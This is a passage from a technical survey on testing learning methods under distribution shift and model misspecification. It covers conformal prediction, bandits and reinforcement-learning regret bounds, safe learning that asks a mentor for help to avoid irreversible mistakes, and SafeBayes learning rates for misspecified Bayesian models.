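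Weighting also cannot correct a change in the relation between inputs and labels, because the density ratio depends only on the inputs.

### A bound for data that are not exchangeable

A user who doesn't know the density ratio may still believe that the shift is small. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, bound the loss of coverage without assuming any particular kind of shift. The original proof works because swapping the new point with any calibration point leaves the joint distribution unchanged. If a swap does change the distribution, then

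coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σᵢ wᵢ d(Z, Zⁱ),

where Z is the full sequence of points, Zⁱ is the same sequence after the new point and calibration point i have changed places, and d is the total variation distance. The user fixes the weights wᵢ in advance. In ordinary split conformal prediction, each of them is 1/(n + 1).

Suppose the 999 calibration points are independent and each comes from a distribution at total variation distance 0.02 from that of the new point. Swapping a calibration point with the new point affects two positions in the sequence, so it shifts the sequence's distribution by a total variation distance of at most 2 × 0.02 − 0.02², or 0.0396. Averaging over the calibration points hardly changes this figure, so guaranteed coverage falls from 90% to about 86%.

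The bound is not always tight. If all the calibration points come from the same distribution, only the new point's distribution can differ, so no event's probability can change by more than 0.02 and coverage is at least 88%. The weaker bound of 86% also holds when each calibration point has a different distribution, as happens when data drift over time.

The weights help when the data drift. Suppose a calibration point's distance from the new point grows by 0.0002 with every step into the past. With equal weights on 999 points, the bound guarantees only about 70% coverage. If each point instead has 0.99 times the weight of the next more recent one, the bound guarantees about 86%. However, the 999 points then carry only as much information as about 200 equally weighted ones, so the threshold is less stable and the ranges may be wider.

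Barber and colleagues tried these weights on 3,444 records of electricity transfers between two Australian states, with a target of 90%. Weighting raised coverage from 85.2% to 89.0% and made the ranges 7% wider. When they shuffled the records as a control, which makes them exchangeable, the unweighted method covered 89.9%. They also calibrated on US counties in the Eastern time zone and predicted changes in the Democratic vote elsewhere. Weighting counties by their similarity raised coverage from 74.3% to 82.0%, still well below 90%.

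In practice, users do not know the distances in the bound, so they cannot use it to certify coverage on a particular data set. They need some outside reason to think that the shift is small or that recent data are more relevant. The guaranteed coverage falls by the same number of percentage points whatever the target, which matters more when the target is high. In the example with distance 0.02, a target of 99% falls to about 95%, so the permitted miss rate rises from 1% to almost 5%.

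### Adaptive thresholds and long-run averages

If the true answer becomes known soon after each prediction, the threshold can respond to mistakes. Gibbs and Candès introduced this idea in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021). A common version updates the threshold q after each round by

new q = old q + η(e − α),

where e is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and η is the step size. With a target of 90%, a miss raises the threshold by 0.9η and a success lowers it by 0.1η. The two balance when one prediction in ten misses.

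The guarantee needs no assumption about where the data come from. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the threshold can't drift far outside that interval, because above 1 every prediction succeeds and below 0 every prediction misses. This limits the total of all the updates, and therefore the difference between the actual and target numbers of misses. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) gives the limit as (1 + η)/η. For η = 0.05 this is 21 misses, which is 21 percentage points over 100 rounds but 0.2 points over 10,000.

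However, a long-run average is a weak guarantee. An algorithm could achieve exactly 90% coverage by returning every possible answer nine times out of ten and an empty set the tenth time. The first paper's bounds for shorter periods assumed that the user knew the size of the shift, that the data followed a hidden Markov model and that nobody retrained the predictor. Gibbs and Candès considered these assumptions unrealistic, and their follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), removed all three.

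Gui and colleagues also found that strict control of the average has a drawback even when the data have not shifted. An ideal algorithm, with exactly 90% coverage in every round, still has a number of misses that varies by chance, with a standard deviation of 30 over 10,000 rounds and 300 over a million. An algorithm that must always stay within 21 misses of the target therefore has to keep making its sets too large or too small to offset this variation.

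An exponent β sets how strictly coverage is controlled, with average coverage over T rounds allowed to differ from the target by at most a constant times T^(−β). When β is at most 1/2, one algorithm can obey this limit on every sequence and still match the error rate of split conformal prediction, up to a constant, on independent data from one distribution. When β is above 1/2, no algorithm can do both, and the total departure from the ideal sets must grow at least as fast as T^β for any algorithm that obeys the limit.

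Their algorithm achieves the best possible rate by running split conformal prediction and intervening only when the limit requires it. The usual adaptive update, whose steps shrink over time, does worse. Ignoring constants, its total error after 10,000 rounds at β = 1/2 is 1,000, compared with 100 for the best algorithm.

### Tests on language models

Even changing a language model's settings can break exchangeability. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) varies two settings while keeping the questions and the trained models the same. The first is temperature, which controls how strongly a model favours its most likely answers. The second is quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory.

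Lowering the temperature can remove a correct answer from the prediction set. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 20% and a wrong one 80%. The right answer's score is 0.80, so a threshold of 0.85 includes it. Halving the temperature squares both probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. The right answer's probability falls to 6% and its score rises to 0.94, so the same threshold now excludes it.

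The audit tested eight small models on four data sets under twelve combinations of settings, with a target coverage of 90%. The table gives coverage averaged over the models for three of the data sets, with all models run at low temperature and strong quantization.

| Data set | Calibrated with the same settings | Average over other settings | Worst other setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (difficult exam questions) | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
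| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBpedia-14 (classifying topics) | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |

On the fourth data set, of commands for mobile phones, coverage changed by only a few points on average. Doula and Mühlhäuser found no simple ordering of settings that would predict how much coverage would fall, and some mismatches raised it. One remedy is to calibrate separately for every setting that might occur and use the highest threshold. This restored the target coverage in nearly all cases, but it makes the prediction sets larger and works only for settings included in the calibration.

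Conformal methods can also remove doubtful claims from a model's written answers, so that what remains is correct with a chosen probability. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) tested this for models that look up documents before they answer. When the calibration questions came from a different distribution from the test questions, the guarantee often failed on all three data sets, which covered factual text, mathematics and general questions. Some ways of scoring claims seemed robust with one language model as the scorer but did worse with another, so a tester has to repeat the check for each model.

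*Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) applies density-ratio weighting to this problem, estimating the ratio from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of each prompt. It reports better coverage than the standard method when the subject of the questions changes. These weights cannot correct the failures Doula and Mühlhäuser found, because only the model's settings changed there, not the prompts.

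## Testing algorithms that learn by acting

In the tests so far, an algorithm's predictions had no effect on the data. For example, predicting too narrow a range for one patient's blood pressure doesn't change which patient comes next. Other algorithms learn from the results of their own decisions, such as which treatment to give or which film to recommend, so those decisions determine which data they get.

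The simplest problem of this kind is the bandit problem, named after slot machines. In each round, the learner picks one of several arms and receives that arm's reward, but doesn't find out what the others would have given. In a contextual bandit, the learner first sees a context, such as a patient's age and test results, and the best arm may depend on it. In reinforcement learning (RL), each action also changes the situation the learner faces next, as a move in chess does.

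A tester can't simply replay old records to test an algorithm that learns by acting. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 records of patients who each received one of ten treatments at random. A new algorithm will agree with the recorded treatment for about 1,000 patients, and the other 9,000 records don't show how its choice would have turned out. If doctors always gave the same treatment to the same kind of patient, there may be no records of a different choice. Matches also become rarer as the sequence of choices gets longer. If each record contains ten random choices between two actions, only about one in 1,024 will match all of the algorithm's choices.

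The learner also causes some of the shift. AISI notes that in RL, the data change as the policy (the rule for choosing actions) improves. A learner that wrongly stops choosing an arm gets no more data from it that could correct the mistake, so two runs of the same algorithm can end very differently. Most of the experiments below therefore use simulations, where the tester can run an algorithm as often as necessary.

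### Regret with random and adversarial rewards

Regret is the reward that a learner loses, over a run of decisions, against the best fixed choice or policy. Suppose there are 10 arms and a million rounds, and each arm's rewards are random draws from a fixed distribution. The best arm pays 0.1 more on average than each of the others. To rule out a worse arm, the learner has to try it about ln(T)/Δ² times, where T is the number of rounds and Δ is the gap. That is about 1,400 tries at a cost of 0.1 each, so the nine worse arms cost about 1,200 in total. (This and the other regret bounds below leave out constant factors.)

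In the adversarial setting, the rewards can follow any pattern, including one designed to mislead the learner. The best possible guarantee for K arms is then of order √(KT), or about 3,200 here. The difference grows with time, and after a billion rounds the two figures are about 1,900 and 100,000.

Many standard methods for random rewards have no useful guarantee against an adversary, because their choices are deterministic. An adversary who knows the method can predict each choice and set the reward to 0 for the chosen arm and 1 for all the others. With ten arms and a million rounds, the learner earns nothing, while the best single arm earns at least 900,000.

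Tsallis-INF (Zimmert and Seldin, 2018) can nevertheless achieve both guarantees, to within a constant factor, without advance information about which kind of rewards it faces. It picks arms at random, giving each arm a probability that falls with the square of its estimated deficit. With random rewards, a worse arm's probability after t rounds is of order 1/(Δ²t). Over T rounds, this adds up to order ln(T)/Δ² tries, which the learner needs anyway. The algorithm never completely stops trying any arm, which protects it if the rewards change.

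Real rewards may lie between these extremes, for example if most clicks on a website are genuine and some come from a competitor's software. Let C be the total amount by which an adversary alters otherwise random rewards. The extra regret is of order √(C × the bound for random rewards). *Improved Analysis of the Tsallis-INF Algorithm in Stochastically Constrained Adversarial Bandits* (2021) refined this result. With C = 1,000, the corruption adds about 1,100 to the bound of 1,200 for random rewards. When C exceeds about 3,000, the adversarial guarantee of 3,200 is better, and it holds however large C is.

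### A linear model that is slightly wrong

With many arms, a learner cannot try each one often, so it usually relies on a model. Suppose a website has 1,000 films, each with 25 features, and the model is that a film's average reward is a weighted sum of its features. Data about one film then helps to predict the rewards of the others. The guarantees over a million rounds are as follows.

| Method | Regret bound |
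|---|---|
| Linear model, correct | 13,000 |
| No model, each film learned separately | 32,000 |
| Linear model, wrong by up to 0.05 per film | 263,000 |

The last figure includes an extra term of ε√d × T, where ε is the largest error of the best linear model and d is the number of features. Here the term is 0.05 × √25 × 1,000,000 = 250,000. Once ε exceeds about 0.004, the linear method has a worse guarantee than the method that ignores the features. A tester should therefore include the latter as a baseline.

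The factor √d arises because small errors can add up. Suppose 25 films each have a different single feature and give a reward of 0.05, and every other film gives zero. A model that predicts zero for every film is never wrong by more than 0.05. But a learner that has tried only those 25 films gives each feature a weight of 0.05. For a film with 0.2 of every feature, it predicts 25 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.25. Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz proved in 2020 that a learner can always choose a few arms to try so that its predictions are off by no more than about ε√d. It may still settle on an arm whose reward is lower than the best arm's by about this much, and lose that amount in every round. The factor √d multiplies the error of a wrong model here, as the density ratio did in regression.

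A construction by Simon Du and others shows why no learner can avoid this in general. Each of a million arms has a random list of 10,000 plus and minus signs as its features. With that many signs, any two lists are almost uncorrelated. One arm gives a reward of 0.67 and the others give nothing. A linear model whose weights follow that arm's list predicts 0.67 for it and a value within 0.05 of zero for every other arm, so its error is below 0.05. But an equally good model exists whichever arm has the reward, so the features don't help the learner find that arm, and it has to try half a million arms on average.

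With only 25 features, the same construction can hide a reward of just 0.03, so it does not show that a regret of 250,000 is unavoidable. A simpler example shows that some of that regret is unavoidable. If a million arms have identical features, and one gives a reward of 0.6 while the others give 0.5, a prediction of 0.55 is off by 0.05 for every arm. Even without noise, the learner needs about 500,000 rounds to find the better arm, which leads to a regret of about 50,000. Both examples need more arms than the learner can try, so they don't apply to the website with 1,000 films.

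The user rarely knows ε. A learner given too small a value relies too heavily on its model, and one given too large a value explores more than necessary. In 2020, Dylan Foster and others showed how to adapt to an unknown ε by running several copies of a contextual bandit algorithm, each with a different guess of ε, and using another bandit algorithm to learn which copy to follow. For linear models, the regret of this method is of order d√T + ε√d × T, the same as if ε were known. In the example this is 25,000 plus 250,000, and the second term is regret from the wrong model, which adapting does not remove.

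### Contextual bandits on more than 500 data sets

These bounds describe the worst case. Bietti, Agarwal and Langford (2018), in *A Contextual Bandit Bake-off*, tested practical methods on ordinary data. They used 525 classification data sets, including medical, text and gene data, and a few data sets of other types. To turn classification into a bandit problem, they treated each possible label as an action and revealed only whether the chosen label was right. They scored each algorithm by its average loss over all its choices, including those it made while still learning.

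They concentrated on five methods.

- **Greedy** predicts the loss of each action and always picks the lowest.
- **ε-greedy** does the same but picks an action at random in a small share of rounds.
- **Bagging** trains several policies on random resamples of the data and picks each action with a probability equal to its share of their votes.
- **Cover-NU** trains several policies that it rewards for differing from one another, and picks among their choices.
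- **RegCB** computes a range of plausible losses for each action and picks the action whose range reaches lowest.

For each pair of methods, the researchers counted the data sets on which one was significantly better. The table shows each method's total wins minus its total defeats against the other four. For the first two columns, the researchers fixed most settings in advance using other data sets. For the last column, they gave every method its best settings for each data set. The coding is the pair of numbers used as the losses for a right and a wrong choice.

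| Method | Fixed settings, coding −1/0 | Fixed settings, coding 0/1 | Best settings, coding −1/0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegCB | +150 | +329 | +85 |
| Greedy | +107 | +7 | −87 |
| Cover-NU | +43 | +92 | +339 |
| Bagging | −104 | −162 | +36 |
| ε-greedy | −196 | −266 | −373 |

With settings fixed across data sets, RegCB performed best overall, and greedy came a close second under the loss coding that generally worked better. Greedy's ranking depended heavily on the coding, which in principle should not matter because it only adds a constant to every loss. With the best settings for each data set, Cover-NU won by a wide margin. Part of this lead may come from a larger search, since Cover-NU had the most settings to choose from.

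RegCB and Greedy, the two leading methods, have weaker worst-case guarantees than the original Cover algorithm. RegCB's guarantee requires its class of models to contain the true relation between contexts and losses, and its regret can grow without control when the class doesn't. Greedy can fail even without contexts. Suppose one arm always gives a reward of 0.5, and another gives 1 with probability 60% and otherwise 0. If a greedy learner tries each once, there is a 40% chance that it gets 0 from the second arm. It then never tries that arm again and loses an expected 100,000 in reward over a million rounds. Cover's guarantee assumes only that rounds are independent draws from one distribution. But it depends on exploring some actions at random, and Bietti and colleagues found that this exploration wasted so many rounds that they removed it in Cover-NU.

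Several features of the data favoured the riskier methods. When contexts vary, a greedy learner tries different actions without any added exploration, because its model predicts that different drugs are best for different patients. Theorists have proved regret bounds for greedy methods under suitable assumptions about this diversity. Greedy was sometimes the best choice on data sets where ordinary supervised learning makes few errors. When noise is low, RegCB's regret can grow only logarithmically, whereas Cover's design may keep its regret growing at the rate √T however easy the problem is. On small data sets, however, Cover-NU seemed to explore more efficiently than either greedy or RegCB.

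The collection may also contain too few hard exploration problems. *Instance-Dependent Complexity of Contextual Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that around 400 of the data sets have only two actions. If exactly one of two labels is right, the result for one reveals the result for the other, so in principle a learner need not explore. However, in that paper's own comparison, RegCB again had the best overall record and beat greedy on a net 122 data sets.

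Bietti and colleagues shuffled the data sets and deliberately left out rewards that change over time, so their ranking doesn't show how the algorithms would perform under shift or against an adversary. They also mention a practical drawback of greedy and the optimistic version of RegCB. Both choose without randomness, so a hospital that used either one couldn't evaluate the next algorithm on the resulting records.

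### Do RL bounds predict practice?

In RL, a learner may have to get many decisions right before it sees any reward. Suppose each of 50 steps offers two actions, and only one of the 2⁵⁰ possible sequences earns a reward of 1. The value of an action, meaning the total reward that a perfect player could still earn after it, is 1 along the winning path and 0 elsewhere. If the features for each situation and action are a list of 55,000 random signs, a linear model can match all the values to within 0.05. But as in the bandit example, the learner can't find the path from the features, and has to try about 500 trillion sequences on average. Du and others used this construction to prove that approximately linear values are not enough for efficient RL. Later results showed that even exactly linear values may not be enough if there are very many actions.

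In practice, RL often succeeds with far less data than such bounds suggest. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, tested whether any bound could predict when this happens. They built 155 environments from Atari games, other video games and grid puzzles, with horizons of 10 to 200 steps. All were deterministic, meaning the same action in the same situation always had the same result. The researchers listed every reachable situation, up to tens of millions in one environment, so that they could compute the bounds exactly. They then ran two popular deep RL algorithms, PPO and DQN, for five million steps in each environment. PPO found an optimal policy in 95 environments and DQN in 117.

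The table compares five bounds with the number of steps PPO needed. The last column gives the share of environments in which a cut-off on the bound correctly predicted whether PPO would succeed. Always predicting success would be correct in 61% of environments.

| Bound | Rank correlation | Typical factor by which it is off | Success predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case over all environments | 0.24 | 72 billion | 63% |
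| Time to try everything at random | 0.35 | 6.3 million | 72% |
| Planning window that ignores later rewards | 0.69 | 110,000 | 75% |
| Systematic exploration | 0.26 | 20 | 67% |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 31 | 86% |

The researchers developed their measure, the effective horizon, from a surprising observation. Suppose a player takes one action and then plays at random until the end. In about two thirds of the environments, the action with the best average result under this random play was also the best action for a perfect player. PPO solved 80 of the 104 environments with this property and only 15 of the other 51.

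Laidlaw and colleagues turned this observation into a simple algorithm. At each step, it tries every sequence of the next k actions, follows each with random play m times, and takes the first action of the sequence with the highest average reward. With A possible actions and T steps per episode, the algorithm takes T²Aᵏm steps in total. The effective horizon H is defined so that T²Aᴴ equals this total at the best choice of k and m. H is close to T when only one sequence of actions earns a reward, and very small when every good action earns one.

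For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, which offers three actions, the worst-case bound is about 10²⁵ steps. The effective horizon is at most 10.2, which gives a bound of about 180 million steps. PPO and DQN needed fewer than 1.5 million, so the new bound is more than a hundred times too high, but close enough to be informative.

This is a good test of theory, because it compares each bound with what happened in familiar environments instead of toy examples. But the bound is a guarantee only for the simple algorithm, so it doesn't prove anything about PPO or DQN. The researchers also discovered the underlying property in the same 155 environments they used for the comparison, which may make their measure look better than it is. A practitioner can't easily compute the effective horizon without a complete table of the environment. The measure also ignores generalisation, the ability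 to apply what worked in one situation to a similar one, which deep RL depends on in random environments.

Other experiments, like those with LIBERO-Pro2.0, measure how well a trained policy performs when the environment changes. Robust-Gymnasium, a 2025 benchmark, lets a tester disturb an agent's observations, rewards or actions, or the environment itself, in more than sixty tasks.

A policy can also stay competent under distribution shift but pursue the wrong goal. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes an experiment with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent jumps over gaps and enemies to reach a coin. In training, the coin is always at the right-hand end, and the agent collects it about 95% of the time. When the tester puts the coin elsewhere, the agent runs past it to the right-hand wall. More training data of the same kind would not help, because "get the coin"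 and "go right" earn the same rewards in that data. A tester who measured only how well the agent avoids enemies would miss this failure.

### Mistakes that cannot be undone

Ordinary regret bounds rely on the assumption that no mistake does lasting harm. A regret of 1,000 over a million rounds is excellent for film recommendations, but for a surgical robot it could mean 1,000 deaths. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that most algorithms with regret guarantees essentially try every possible behaviour. The proofs allow this by assuming that the learner can always recover, for example because someone regularly resets the environment or because every situation can be reached from every other.

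Some proofs hide the assumption in their definition of regret, which compares the learner with the best policy from the learner's current situation. After a learner crashes its car, it has no further regret, because no policy could drive the wrecked car any better. Plaut and colleagues instead compare two complete runs from the same start, so the learner's regret keeps growing for as long as the better driver would have kept driving.

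Under this stricter definition, no learner can succeed by trial and error alone. Suppose one of two buttons leads to a reward of 1 in every later round, the other leads to 0 forever, and the learner can't tell them apart beforehand. Any learner will pick the wrong button half the time and earn nothing from then on. Plaut and colleagues call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. A guarantee therefore needs a further assumption, so they assume that the learner can ask a mentor to show what the mentor would do in the current situation.

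*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that, in general, a learner must either keep asking a mentor for help at a constant rate or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where there are no catastrophes, the learner can ask less and less often, and the total extra risk of catastrophe over the whole run still approaches zero as the planned run gets longer.

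The method also needs a property called local generalisation. If the mentor's action is safe in one situation, it must be nearly as safe in a similar one, with the extra risk growing at most in proportion to the distance between the situations. For instance, a treatment that suits a patient with a 3 mm spot on an X-ray should usually suit one with a 3.1 mm spot. In each round, the algorithm works as follows.

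1. An ordinary learning algorithm proposes an action.
2. The learner finds the most similar earlier situation in which it asked because the situation was unfamiliar and the mentor took that action.
3. If the distance is below a threshold, the learner takes the proposed action.
4. Otherwise, it asks the mentor and copies the answer.

The ordinary algorithm limits how often the proposals are wrong, and the threshold limits the harm from each wrong proposal that the learner follows. The total risk is at most the product of these two limits. If the threshold shrinks as the run gets longer, this product goes to zero even if the number of wrong proposals grows.

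Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues extended this from avoiding catastrophe to earning rewards. In environments with traps and infinitely many situations, both the regret against the mentor and the number of questions are of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Over a million rounds, that is about 32,000 questions (3% of rounds) with one dimension and about 530,000 (53%) with ten. With ten dimensions, it would take 10⁴⁴ rounds for the share to fall to 1%. The guarantee covers a very wide range of environments, but in high dimensions the learner hardly becomes independent in any realistic time. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use, and suggest that earlier examples could considerably reduce the number of questions.

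The proof also assumes that the learner measures similarity perfectly. Plaut's account of CoinRun shows how difficult this can be. In a follow-up experiment, the agent could hand control to a mentor when its situation seemed unfamiliar. Several sophisticated detectors did no better than asking the mentor for help at random at the start of a level. One of the two best methods asked with a fixed probability at every step, so the agent usually got help if it was taking a long time. That works in CoinRun only because going to the wall is harmless, and it wouldn't protect the agent if pursuing the wrong goal killed it.

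### Learning without a mentor

If nobody is available to help, a learner may still be able to decline to act. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, studied a contextual bandit in which the learner can either follow an existing policy, whose reward is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative, or abstain and receive 0. The policy works well for one familiar input, and its reward changes at a limited rate as inputs become less familiar. When the learner abstains, it does not find out what the policy would have earned.

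A simple example proves that a learner needs caution. Suppose an input lies at distance 2 from a familiar input with probability 1/2, at distance 4 with probability 1/4, at distance 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. The average distance is infinite. If the reward falls by 1 for each unit of distance, a learner that always acts in the first round has infinite expected regret, however well it does later.

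Caution can also fail. Suppose a run lasts a million rounds and every input is at distance one million. The policy may earn 1 every round, or it may lose almost a million the first time the learner tries it. Trying it once can lose about as much reward as never trying it, so no learner can guarantee that its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

Between these extremes, Liaw and Plaut give an algorithm that divides the inputs near the familiar one into small cells. It follows the policy in each cell until there is enough evidence that the reward there is negative. Further out, it always abstains. It explores a larger region in longer runs. If the inputs are independent draws from any fixed distribution, the average regret per round goes to zero, but the bound again gets exponentially worse with the number of dimensions.

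Plaut also reports a simple test of abstention in language models that use tools such as web browsers. Twelve models carried out 144 simulated tasks, and another model rated the safety and helpfulness of each run from 0 to 3. A prompt that told the models when to quit raised safety by 0.40 points on average and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. Plaut notes that no comparison prompt asked for safety without mentioning quitting, so the gain may have come from the reminder to be careful.

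All of these guarantees assume that some part of the learner's model is right. Plaut and colleagues require a known class that contains the mentor's policy, and Liaw and Plaut require rewards that change gradually. AISI's open questions include the harder problem of finding an algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds even when the environment contains traps and may lie outside the learner's hypothesis class. AISI knows of no earlier work on this problem.

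AISI suggests testing learners on password-guessing games. Suppose a computer locks permanently after three wrong passwords, but every model in the learner's class allows unlimited attempts. The learner would guess freely and lose access in the third round. In the linear bandit, a wrong model reduced the reward by at most a limited amount in each round, and the learner could keep earning rewards. In the password game, the run ends before the learner has data showing that the model was wrong.

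## Testing inference when the assumed model is wrong

In the password game, the evidence that the model was wrong came too late, and for some questions it never comes. A tester can compare a predicted blood pressure with the measured one, but nobody directly observes a drug's average effect in a whole population, or how much a person values accuracy over politeness. Methods that infer such quantities rely on a model of how those quantities produce the data. If the model is wrong, a method can predict new data well and still infer the wrong value, so high held-out accuracy may be weak evidence that the inference is correct.

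### What Bayesian inference guarantees

Bayesian inference starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible values of an unknown parameter θ, and a likelihood, which gives the probability of the data for each value. Together they give the posterior:

posterior(θ) ∝ prior(θ) × p(data | θ).

A 95% credible interval is a range that contains θ with posterior probability 95%.

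If the model with some parameter value produced the data, then under regularity conditions the posterior approaches a narrow Gaussian around that value as data accumulate. This result is the Bernstein–von Mises theorem. Credible intervals also approach the right coverage, so about 95% of repeated samples give a 95% interval that contains the true value.

*Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) reviews how Bayesian inference behaves when no parameter value in the model gives the true distribution. Under suitable conditions, the posterior still narrows to a single value, the one whose distribution has the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution and therefore the best average log score on new data. Kleijn and van der Vaart proved in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) that this can hold even for models with infinitely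 many parameters. However, the width of the posterior is generally not a correct measure of the uncertainty about that value.

Suppose a model assumes that measurements have a standard deviation of 1, when the true value is 2. With 100 measurements and a very broad prior, the posterior for the mean has a standard deviation of 0.1, but the sample mean actually varies by 0.2. The 95% interval therefore covers the true mean only 67% of the time. With 10,000 measurements, the interval is ten times narrower, but its coverage is still 67%. More data generally don't correct a wrong likelihood, although they usually reduce the effect of a bad prior.

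The parameter value that the posterior concentrates on may also be a poor summary of the data. Under a Gaussian model with standard deviation 1, the log loss is about 1.4 for a typical measurement and 51 for one that is 10 standard deviations from the mean, so a few outliers can shift the estimate substantially. A heavier-tailed Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom reduces the outlier's loss to about 8. Jewson also describes methods that replace the log loss with one that limits the influence of outliers. These methods are somewhat less accurate if the original model was right, and under misspecification each loss may lead to a different parameter value.

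*Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors* (Brunel, 2026) shows that the posterior becomes Gaussian without the usual technical smoothness assumptions, whether or not the model is correct. But it requires the logarithms of the prior and the likelihood to be concave in the parameter, which rules out posteriors with separate peaks.

### A regression with points that are too easy

These results all describe what happens with enough data. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, show how misleading a posterior can be before then, starting with a small example. In it, a model assumes that a coin's probability of heads is either 0.2 or 0.8, but the coin is fair. Both values are equally wrong, yet if 55 of 100 tosses are heads, the posterior favours 0.8 by a million to one. A fair coin produces a result at least this lopsided,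 in either direction, in more than a third of runs of 100 tosses.

The main experiment uses ordinary linear regression, which assumes that the noise has the same variance for every input. It uses two kinds of generated data, both with 50 features.

- **Correct model:** every feature is Gaussian, and Y = 0.1 × (X₁ + X₂ + X₃ + X₄) plus noise with variance 1/40.
- **Wrong model:** a coin toss decides the type of each example. After heads, all the features and Y are exactly zero. After tails, the example follows the rule above, but the noise has variance 1/20.

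The second data set violates only the assumption of constant noise. The true rule is still in the model, and the average noise variance is still 1/40. The extra points lie exactly on the surface that the learner should find, so they look helpful.

The learner was not told how many features mattered, so it averaged models with the first p features, for every p from 0 to 50, weighted by their posterior probabilities. This worked very well with constant noise. When the easy points were mixed in, the posterior favoured models with far too many features. Up to about 100 examples, the learner's average squared error was about three times that of the best rule, and the learner also underestimated its errors.

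It did recover with much more data, but recovery took considerably longer when the researchers enlarged the class by offering 100 candidate features instead of 50. When the noise was constant, as assumed, the larger class made almost no difference.

### Why the posterior goes wrong

The learner predicts with a mixture of many regression models, and the mixture's predictions can be unlike those of any single model in it. Grünwald and van Ommen examined a version of the experiment with one input and its powers as features. At zero, where half of the data lie, the mixture predicted Y with very little spread and had an excellent log score. Elsewhere its predictions were off-centre, but the resulting loss in score was smaller than the gain at zero. In the main experiment, the mixture had a better total log score than the best single distribution in the model up to about 100 examples.

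If the model and prior were right, a lead as large as the one at 90 examples would have a probability below e⁻³⁰, or one in ten trillion. A tester who checked only the log score on new data would have approved this posterior and missed the problem that shows up in the squared error.

This can't happen if the class of distributions is convex, meaning it contains every mixture of its members. The 2022 review *Bernstein - von Mises theorem and misspecified models* also connects convexity with where the posterior concentrates. For linear regression, convexity would require allowing the noise to follow any mixture of Gaussians, which Grünwald and van Ommen consider impractical.

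They also propose tracking the gap between the average log loss of individual parameter values under the posterior and the log loss of their mixture. Suppose two values have equal posterior weight and give the next outcome probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The mixture gives it a probability of 0.5, for a log loss of 0.69, while the two separate losses average 1.20. The gap of 0.51 is large because the two values disagree. If the model is right, such gaps should soon become small as the posterior concentrates, so a total that keeps growing quickly suggests misspecification. The theorem behind this requires bounded density ratios, a condition that the regression model does not meet.

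### Lowering the learning rate

The repair is to raise the likelihood to a power η, the learning rate:

posterior(θ) ∝ prior(θ) × p(data | θ)^η.

At η = 1 this is ordinary Bayesian inference, and at η = 0 the data have no effect. At η = 0.4, 100 examples carry about as much weight against the prior as 40 normally would. In the example with the wrong standard deviation, η = 1/4 doubles the width of the credible interval for the mean and restores its 95% coverage.

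The right η depends on the unknown true distribution. Grünwald and van Ommen's method, SafeBayes, chooses it as follows.

1. Take a grid of learning rates, such as 25 values from 1 down to 1/256.
2. For each rate, go through the examples in order, and before each one compute the posterior from the earlier examples.
3. Calculate the log loss of each parameter value on the next example, and average these losses over the posterior.
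4. Choose the rate with the smallest total.

The order of operations in the third step matters. Standard Bayesian methods average the predictions before calculating the loss, which gives 0.69 instead of 1.20 in the example above. A posterior can therefore score well by mixing parameter values that are individually poor. Choosing η this way did not correct the problem, and neither did cross-validation with the log loss. Cross-validation with squared error worked.

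With SafeBayes, the regression needed about twice as many examples to reach a given error as it did with constant noise. That is as good as one could expect, since half the examples contain almost no information. Extra candidate features hardly affected the regression.

SafeBayes has several drawbacks. When the model was correct, it did slightly worse than ordinary Bayes in the main experiment, although it did better in a variant with a single large model. It also takes more computation, because testing 25 learning rates on 100 examples requires 2,500 posteriors. The existing proof that it converges requires bounded density ratios, which Gaussian noise does not have. The proof also covers an average of all the posteriors computed along the way, not the final one that most users would want.

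Grünwald and van Ommen concede that they chose their data to cause trouble, and say that whether real data behave like this needs further study. The effect was weaker but persisted when the easy points were only close to zero. With one commonly recommended prior, ordinary Bayes worked well until they increased the share of easy points.

### What a learning rate cannot repair

A single learning rate η changes the weight of the whole likelihood, so it can't correct each parameter separately. For example, a study might measure two quantities, with an assumed standard deviation that is right for the first but half the true value for the second. Setting η = 1/4 then corrects the interval for the second quantity but makes the interval for the first twice as wide as it should be.

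Lowering the learning rate η also does little for predictions once there are enough data. *Predictive performance of power posteriors* (McLatchie, Fong and colleagues, 2024) proves that once the posterior has concentrated, all learning rates within a fixed positive range lead to nearly the same predictions, whether or not the model is right. In the example with 100 measurements, changing η from 1 to 1/4 widens the predicted range for the next measurement by only 1.5%, but the range would have to double to be accurate. Most of the uncertainty about a new measurement comes from the assumed noise, which η does not affect.

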